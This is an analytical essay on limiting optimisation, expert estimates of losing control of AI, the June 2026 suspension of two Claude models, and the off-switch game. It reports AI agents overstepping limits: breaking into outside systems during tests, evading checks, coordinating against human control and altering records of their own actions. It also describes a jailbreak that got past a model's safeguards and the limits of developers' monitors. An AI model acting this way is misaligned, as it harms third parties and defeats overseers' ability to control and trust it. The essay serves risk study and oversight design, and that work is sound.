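Most of the proofs support the middle steps of the argument, but its conclusion depends most on the last claim in the table. This doesn't make the conclusion false. A developer may reasonably want a limit because the last claim could be true, even if they don't think anyone has shown that it is.

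### What a limit on optimisation could mean

Maier and colleagues suggest that developers could stop training early, leaving a safety margin, or limit the model's size so that it cannot improve beyond a certain point.

A safety margin needs some estimate of where the danger begins, and proponents of the argument say nobody can make one. In the faulty-scorer example, the best policy is to stop after eight options, but only someone who already knew about the fault could work that out. Any fixed limit on a real system would be partly a guess, and might come too late, or so early that it gives up a lot of useful ability.

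Restricting a model's size would make it less capable, and so less able to resist people, but it would not stop the model from exploiting a bad metric, since even simple game-playing agents do that. The limit should not apply to the reward model, because Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models made over-optimisation less severe.

Neth discusses a more flexible rule called "chill optimization". Developers optimise until things start to get worse, then stop, repair the proxy and start again. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, which they could check with a test kept out of training. Even this can be difficult. When Facebook sent fewer notifications, the change looked bad for months before it looked good. The rule also depends on people being able to stop the system, so it is most useful while they clearly still can. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning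 in roughly this way in the summer of 2026, but only after a break-in at another company prompted it to.

Developers can also limit optimisation after training by generating fewer candidate answers before choosing one, or by giving an agent less time. Shorter runs would probably have made OpenAI's agents less likely to look for a way out in July, but agents would also fail at some long tasks they could otherwise finish. Unlike a legal ban on building certain systems, such a limit is easy to adjust as evidence comes in.

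## How expert assessments rate the risk of losing control

The likelihood of losing control partly determines how much performance developers should give up to limit optimisation. The broadest assessment is the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies commented on drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The report reviews existing research and does not make its own estimate of the probability of losing control.

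### Three conditions for losing control

Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for a severe loss of control. AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gave them the opportunity.

The relevant capabilities include deceiving people, carrying out long plans, evading monitoring and making working copies of the AI on other computers. The propensity could come from a person's instructions or from goals that nobody intended. The environment covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it is allowed to do. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

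Expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI systems "varies greatly". Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Some of the observations behind that judgement are now out of date.

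| Observation in February 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Agents reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, and reliably fail at longer ones | Overtaken: agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more |
| The worrying behaviours appear in rudimentary form, in laboratory settings | Partly overtaken: agents under test have broken into real organisations' systems |
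| Models that show them usually fail in basic ways or get caught | Partly overtaken: some break-ins succeeded, and developers noticed them late |
| No system can combine these capabilities over long periods in the real world | Weakened: the agents that attacked Hugging Face planned, coordinated and evaded checks for days |
| Models cannot reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers | No known incident contradicts it |

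Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers another such case besides the Hugging Face attack. The UK's AI Security Institute set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of a harmful propensity, but they show how hard detection can be. One dates from January 2026, before the *International AI Safety Report* appeared. Anthropic missed it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts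 and found it only in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

The main judgement from February still holds, because people regained control in every known case and models could work unaided for only a limited time. In June, METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested before had failed. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

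### Forecasts by experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same group of people about AI every few months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. An earlier round, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), gives an idea of who takes part. It included 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 people at policy think tanks). It also included 58 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, and 1,022 members of the public.

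The main question in 2026 was how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years. The panel answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers. The middle column, which assumes neither scenario, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

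| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario assumed | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one occurred.

The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by the end of 2050, defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a rough 16% chance of one by 2031.

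These figures estimate the risk of AI disasters above a set scale of deaths or damage, not the risk of losing control of AI. The 2% and 10% therefore count deaths even when people could still switch the AI off, for example if terrorists used AI to design a pathogen or a faulty AI controller blacked out a city's hospitals. They leave out AI systems that nobody could shut down, unless those systems also killed people or did damage on the required scale.

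MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives much more alarming estimates, but it uses a far lower threshold for catastrophe. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations took no new precautions. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm to things like privacy or democratic norms.

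The MIT figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is 9.9%. The highest MIT figure, 21.5% for AI possessing dangerous capabilities, is not far from the roughly 16% for a LEAP harm event, which has the same financial threshold, so the two groups may disagree less than their headlines suggest. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) presented the 21.5% as one in five scientists, but it is the average probability the experts gave.

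In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The median answer was a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Some respondents answered a narrower question about the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

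Those answers are inconsistent, because failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were large, so the wording probably accounts for much of the gap. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that answers depend on seemingly unimportant framing choices, so it repeats every version of its questions in each survey. The survey also predates capable agents, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

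In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also put the catastrophe question to four leading language models. Their median estimates were 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than twice the experts' figures. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting test in July. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to less traditional questions, such as those that depend on a scenario. The models were also trained on a lot of human writing about AI risk, so their answers are not an independent check on that writing.

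### Grading a loss of control

Surveys would be easier to compare if they used the same severity scale. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) builds a scale by placing 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

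Stix and colleagues describe three grades of loss of control: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A deviation causes too little economic damage to meet the threshold US agencies use for national-level events. People can still contain a bounded loss of control, but not a strict one, such as human extinction. Stix and colleagues say the boundaries between grades are inexact, and they do not estimate how likely any grade is.

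The scale uses economic impact as the proxy for both axes, which makes some cases hard to place. For example, an AI program that kept copying itself and that nobody could delete, but that did little damage, would be extremely persistent but hardly severe. The scale also leaves out gradual disempowerment because the effects are so uncertain, so it is of little help with passive loss of control.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, presents a scale that grades warning signs rather than the eventual damage, an approach borrowed from intelligence agencies. The seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in behaviour.

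| Level | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Repeated incidents in use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more signs in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, and correction ineffective |

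Only level 5 resembles loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. A case with clear signs but little damage can reach a high level on this scale and still be a deviation on Apollo's.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places three of the summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, at level 2. The rating of the Hugging Face attack is debatable. The agents took over servers, disguised what they had done and coordinated with one another to get round human control, which arguably amounts to three signs in one case, with measurable harm. But they were being tested, not in ordinary use, and such incidents are not widespread. The description of level 4 is unclear about whether a case must meet every criterion or only some, so two careful readers could place the same attack two levels apart.

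*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts loss-of-control cases by what people could do about them. If regaining control would be possible but require extreme sacrifices, emergency planning is worthwhile, with automatic circuit breakers for accidents and gradually stronger countermeasures for an AI system that resists. If regaining control would be impossible, the only useful work is restricting beforehand what an AI system could attack.

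### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the particular models the company had in July, whereas surveys cover AI in general. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings.

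Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment affecting all its behaviour. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

Anthropic calls its safeguards, the last layer of protection, "likely" to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in certain contexts. It calls them only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown, which is where they matter most. It also concedes that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes.

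In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

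Agreement on these grounds is temporary, because each new model is more capable than the one before. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR's 38 tasks were not hard enough to show the limits of Mythos 5's abilities, and METR had to rely partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

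METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November. The review covers the risk that AI speeds up AI research, which would also mean that any reassurance based on limited capabilities holds for less time. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

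### The sceptics' case

The best-known sceptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new method has to become a product, and people and institutions then have to reorganise their work around it. This takes longest in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that this slow pace would give society time to notice and correct problems.

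Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. An intelligent system does not automatically have power, and people can limit how much it gets in many ways that don't require perfect alignment, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and giving each program only the access it needs. Companies have a commercial reason to use these methods, because a system that nobody can control is a bad product.

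Their main argument about misalignment is that, because of how organisations adopt technology, a system that badly misread its instructions would do so in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They accept that models sometimes deceive, but treat this as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

A second essay by the pair, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), disputes the probability estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements expressed as percentages.

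### Replies to the sceptics

The events of 2026 count against part of this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had released the model that most of them ran on. Gradual adoption, in which systems are given more access after a successful trial in minor jobs, is little protection against a system that takes access for itself while its developer is still evaluating it.

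Good behaviour in minor jobs is also weaker evidence if models can tell when someone is testing them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to know whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent".

In 2025, the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. By November 2026, according to Alexander, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. The prediction now looks less likely to be right, though a narrow lead might not count as meaningful.

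Other parts of their case have held up better. Ordinary security measures would almost certainly have prevented the July attack, as one would expect if control is largely a matter of engineering. A sceptic can add that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents run with. But OpenAI received an alert in June and let the tests continue, so having good controls is not enough unless people also act on them.

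The two sides are closer than they may appear. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with some of the people behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems for now, and that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They disagreed mainly about whether such AI would arrive soon.

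### Why the experts disagree

People can end up very far apart through several moderate disagreements. Suppose two people estimate the chance that each of the three conditions for losing control comes true, given the ones before it. These figures are invented:

| | Capabilities | Propensity | Environment, with people failing to stop it | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried person | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
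| Sceptical person | 30% | 10% | 4% | 0.12% |

Neither person holds an extreme view about capabilities or propensity, but their totals differ by a factor of about 170.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

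They then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Neither group changed its views much during the project, although each had heard the other's arguments at length. Much of the disagreement seems to come from different general expectations about how fast the world changes and how well institutions respond.

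A median also doesn't show how unsure each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

Forecasters' past accuracy gives some reason to take the concerned side more seriously than its numbers alone would. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, or about 4% a year if spread evenly. AI helped solve one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and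 company leaders slightly overestimated it.

That record concerns capabilities, and a forecaster who misjudges how fast AI improves may still be right about whether people will keep control of it. The record matters most for the LEAP figures that assume slow or rapid progress, because the rapid-progress figures deserve more weight if progress keeps beating expectations. It is somewhat unclear how much weight the panel itself gives to rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows that a question about the scenarios was easy to misread. The answers mixed panellists' beliefs about the future with their beliefs about the panel's judgement. The LEAP team corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

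### How far the numbers can guide decisions

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to use it, and small probabilities are hard to check at all. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. Seeing none of the 100 happen would therefore favour the second forecaster only modestly, and with loss of control there is only one case to check.

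Some decisions hardly depend on whether the risk is 2% or 10%. A 2% chance of an event that kills 800 million people amounts to 16 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance to 80 million. Even a tenth of the lower figure would justify keeping good logs, isolating tests from the internet and rehearsing a shutdown, which are small burdens by comparison. These measures also help with the smaller disasters that most forecasters expect.

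The estimates matter more when deciding on a long pause in AI development, which would delay medical and scientific benefits and be hard to enforce. A 20% risk could easily justify a pause, but many people would say a 0.12% risk does not. Cotra reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders now consider the risk urgent enough to slow down soon. But a probability alone is not enough to tell whether a given measure would work. A pause is less useful if the danger comes mainly from careless testing, and better testing is less useful if the danger comes mainly from models that hide their intentions.

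A judgement like METR's is more useful to a company deciding what to do with its next model, because it covers particular systems and gives a reason that can stop being true. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are low, the developer can decide in advance which test result would mean this no longer holds, and what it would then do. Anthropic had set such a threshold for automated research, and METR could say only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed it.

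## Whether to keep a system running while it is corrected

A developer that finds a fault in a model also has to decide whether to keep the model in use during the repair. The US government made that decision for Anthropic on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, and they returned on 1 July.

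The order was a security measure, prompted by officials' fear that hostile users would get round the models' safeguards. The dispute had nothing to do with the scores Anthropic had used in training. But few AI systems with so many users have been shut down completely and then restored, so the episode is useful evidence of the drawbacks of a complete stop and of how one ends.

### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

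Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model. When Anthropic released them on 9 June, it offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

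After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model. Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

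Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department inform a particular company that it needs a licence, where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had long published advice that using software remotely is not an export. A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's code or weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the technology. Rozenshtein (2026),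 in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible on its face but the facts unclear.

It was unclear how serious the bypass was, because the two sides described it very differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, suspending access prevented very little harm. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and completed them after the government had acted.

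### What the stop cost and how it ended

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5, the recalled model, to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them probably lost little, because the model had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept running. But some customers already depended on it. TechSpot reported that Legion, a San Jose company that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued the government and said that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive.

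More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also objected, signing a letter that asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla had used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it then fixed in a single version of its Firefox browser. If defenders lose such a tool for long enough, an attacker may find flaws of this kind first. Nobody has measured how many flaws went unfixed during the 18 days before the government lifted the order.

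On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for listed organisations, which included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 the next day.

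In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and staff to help test them.

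The technical repair was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic could build it while Fable 5 was offline because it had a written description of the fault and could reproduce it. A fault that appears only when millions of people use a system would be much harder to repair while the system is offline.

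### Choices between running and stopping

Full service and full suspension are the two ends of a range, and the June episode passed through several points on it.

| Choice | What changes | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollback | An earlier version replaces the faulty one | OpenAI's return to an older GPT-4o in April 2025 | The earlier version may have the same fault |
| Fewer permissions | The system does less | Fable 5 with its new classifier | Harmless uses suffer too |
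| Fewer users | Only selected people have access | Mythos 5 from 26 June | Someone must choose the users, and the rest lose the benefit |
| Running beside a human decision | The system produces results, but people decide | A hospital whose doctors choose patients for a programme themselves | People may defer to the system, or take much longer |
| Full suspension | Nobody uses the system | Both models from 12 June | All the benefits stop |

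A developer can keep a system running and roll it back for only some requests. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which amounts to a rollback for that one request. The user still gets an answer, and Fable 5 handles everything else.

A system under correction can run alongside human decision-makers in two ways. In the first, people see its recommendation before they decide, but they may accept it out of habit, and the fault then does nearly as much damage as before. In the second, people decide without seeing the recommendation, and engineers compare the two afterwards. The system can't influence any decision, but the developer still learns how it performs on real cases. Because people must make every decision themselves, this second arrangement suits a hospital better than a feed that ranks billions of posts.

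Choosing a smaller group of users raises a question of fairness. When the government restored some organisations' access to Mythos 5, critics said its way of deciding which ones to trust was unfair and opaque. A developer that wants to learn about a fault must also choose carefully because expert users may never make the mistakes that expose it.

### Reasons to run and reasons to stop

The simplest reason to keep a faulty system running is that it may still do more good than harm. The hospital algorithm gave too few places to Black patients, but some of the sick people it selected presumably benefited. Running a system also produces information about its faults. OpenAI learned from public complaints how flattering its April 2025 update was, after its own tests had missed the problem.

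Users' dependence on a system is another reason to keep it running, and it grows with time. Three days after Fable 5's release, few people had built their work around it. Users had relied on GPT-4o for more than a year, and their objections led OpenAI to restore it within a day. A developer that suspects a serious fault therefore has some reason to stop the system early, when fewer people depend on it. People who lose a service may also move to something worse. The computer security expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American that under an outright ban "you effectively do lose control", because people find other ways to get what they want.

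However, a harmful system that is left running during the repair keeps doing harm, which may be impossible to undo. A patient whose illness gets worse because they had no place in a care programme does not recover when engineers change the label, and fixing the flaw that let agents copy Hugging Face's private data does not make that data private again.

A developer also learns less from keeping a system running if the system can distort the evidence, even unintentionally. Users' ratings made ChatGPT's flattering update look better than it was. In July, OpenAI's agents went further and altered some records of their own actions. In both cases, another month of the same data would have increased the developer's confidence without improving its understanding. The developer then needs evidence that the system has not influenced, which may be easier to collect with the system off.

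Whoever decides whether to keep a system running often receives the benefits while someone else bears the harm. In July, OpenAI stood to gain the test results, while Hugging Face suffered the break-in. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will keep a system running too long, even if it calculates them correctly.

### A calculation

Suppose a faulty system produces benefits worth 10 a week, and will produce 12 a week once engineers correct it. Correcting it takes four weeks if it keeps running, because engineers can learn from its use, and six weeks if they stop it. Let h be the expected harm each week the faulty version runs. The corrected version does no harm.

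After six weeks the system is in the same state either way, so only those six weeks matter. Stopping yields nothing. Running yields four weeks at 10 and two weeks at 12, minus four weeks of harm:

4 × 10 + 2 × 12 − 4h = 64 − 4h.

This is positive, and running is therefore better, only if the expected harm h is below 16 a week. A system worth 10 a week should keep running even when it does harm worth 15 a week, because running brings the corrected version two weeks sooner, which is worth 24. The answer is therefore very sensitive to the assumption that running speeds up the repair.

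| Situation | Running beats the alternative if weekly harm is below |
| --- | --- |
| As above: four weeks running, six weeks stopped | 16 |
| Correction takes six weeks either way | 10 |
| Correction takes six weeks running, four weeks stopped | 6 |
| As in the first row, but a harmless older version worth 8 a week can fill in for six weeks | 4 |

In the third row, the team is too busy containing damage to find its cause. The last row shows why rollback is so attractive when a sound earlier version exists. The older version earns 48 over the six weeks, so the faulty one has to earn more than 48, rather than just more than zero, to justify keeping it running.

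A partial restriction can be better than either running the system unrestricted or stopping it. Suppose engineers block the riskiest uses, which keeps 70% of the benefit and only 20% of the harm, and the correction still takes four weeks. The total becomes 52 − 0.8h, where h is the weekly harm without restrictions. If h is 10, the restricted system yields 44, compared with 24 for running without restrictions and 0 for stopping. The restricted system is the best of the three whenever h is between 3.75 and 65. Real restrictions will rarely separate good uses from bad ones so neatly, but they don't have to be very precise to be worthwhile.

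### A small chance of an enormous loss

Expected harm includes rare disasters as well as everyday damage, and a rare disaster can make up most of the total. If ordinary harm is only 5 a week, keeping the system running comes out 44 ahead. But that figure leaves out any rare disaster, such as a much larger loss with a 0.1% chance of happening each week, or about 0.4% over the four weeks.

| Size of the loss | Expected loss over four weeks | Advantage of running |
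| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 4 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 400 | −356 |

Running the system is no longer worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds about 11,000. If the loss has no upper limit, no benefit is large enough to outweigh it, however small its probability. A needless stop in this example loses at most 64, but the loss from running the system when it should have been stopped has no upper limit.

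Taken literally, this reasoning would forbid running almost any system, since one can imagine some way for nearly all of them to cause a catastrophe. Stopping a system can also increase the chance of disaster, for instance if defenders lose the tool that would have found a flaw in a power grid. The relevant number is therefore how much running the system changes the chance of disaster, and anyone who relies on that number should be able to describe how the disaster would happen. A hospital's risk score has no plausible path to an unbounded loss, while an agent that can take over servers has at least the beginning of one.

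A developer can't tell from experience alone whether a system is safe enough to keep running. With a possible loss of 100,000, running it is worthwhile only if the weekly chance of a disaster is below roughly 1 in 9,000. To be 95% confident of that from the system's record alone, the developer would need about 27,000 weeks without a disaster. Running many copies at once would provide those weeks faster, but copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, so their records are not independent. For losses of this size, the developer has to judge the risk from what the system can do and what it has access to.

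### The off-switch game

The calculation assumes that people can stop the system if they decide to. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) when a machine would have reason to let them. In their model, a machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's objective is to do whatever is good for the human but, unlike the human, it isn't sure what that is.

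Suppose the machine thinks its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

Waiting wins, so the machine has a reason of its own to leave the switch alone. In general, if u is the value of the action, then

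E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome from the action. The benefit comes from the machine's uncertainty, since a human's decision is worth waiting for only if it might differ from the machine's own.

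An agent that treats a human's decision to correct it as information about its goal gains by accepting the correction. This is an answer to the argument from instrumental convergence that capable agents will resist correction. But it assumes that the human always decides correctly and that the agent's uncertainty about its goal is realistic, and both assumptions can fail.

### Human error and misplaced confidence

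If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e for every kind of action, the value of waiting falls from 6 to 6 − 14e. It stays above zero until the human is wrong about 43% of the time, so even a fairly poor overseer is useful to this machine.

But people's mistakes are unlikely to be so evenly spread. An overseer who judges by a misleading score may allow every good action and most of the bad ones. If m is the share of bad actions that the overseer lets through, waiting is worth 6 − 8m. Once m exceeds 75%, this is negative, and the machine would do better to switch itself off. OpenAI's staff let bad actions through in June, when they allowed the tests to continue after an alert.

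A machine tolerates less human error when it is more confident that its action is good. In the table, only this confidence varies, and the payoffs stay the same.

| Machine's confidence | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
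| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that acts without waiting for its overseer is not a problem if its confidence is justified. A person who is wrong one time in ten shouldn't overrule a machine that is wrong one time in a hundred. But if the machine is overconfident, the off switch can fail when people need it. Suppose an action gains 10 if it is good and loses 20 if it is bad. The machine calculates a 99% chance that the action is good, but the true chance is 60%, and the overseer is wrong 5% of the time. The machine acts at once because it calculates an average result of 9.7, but the actual average is −2. Waiting for the overseer would have produced an average of 5.3.

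Optimising a proxy metric could easily produce a machine that is certain of its objective. If training rewards only a score, the system has no evidence that the score leaves something out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend that designers make machines uncertain about their objectives. But the uncertainty has to cover the right possibilities. A machine that is unsure how much weight to put on speed and accuracy, but whose possible objectives don't include privacy, will not wait for a human on a question of privacy. Its uncertainty will also shrink as it learns, even if it is learning from a flawed source and its accuracy isn't improving.

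The game also assumes that the machine aims to serve the human's interests. An agent that optimises only for passing a test gains nothing by letting a human decide whether to stop it, so it has no reason to wait for that decision. For such agents, developers need a switch that works whether or not the agent cooperates.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

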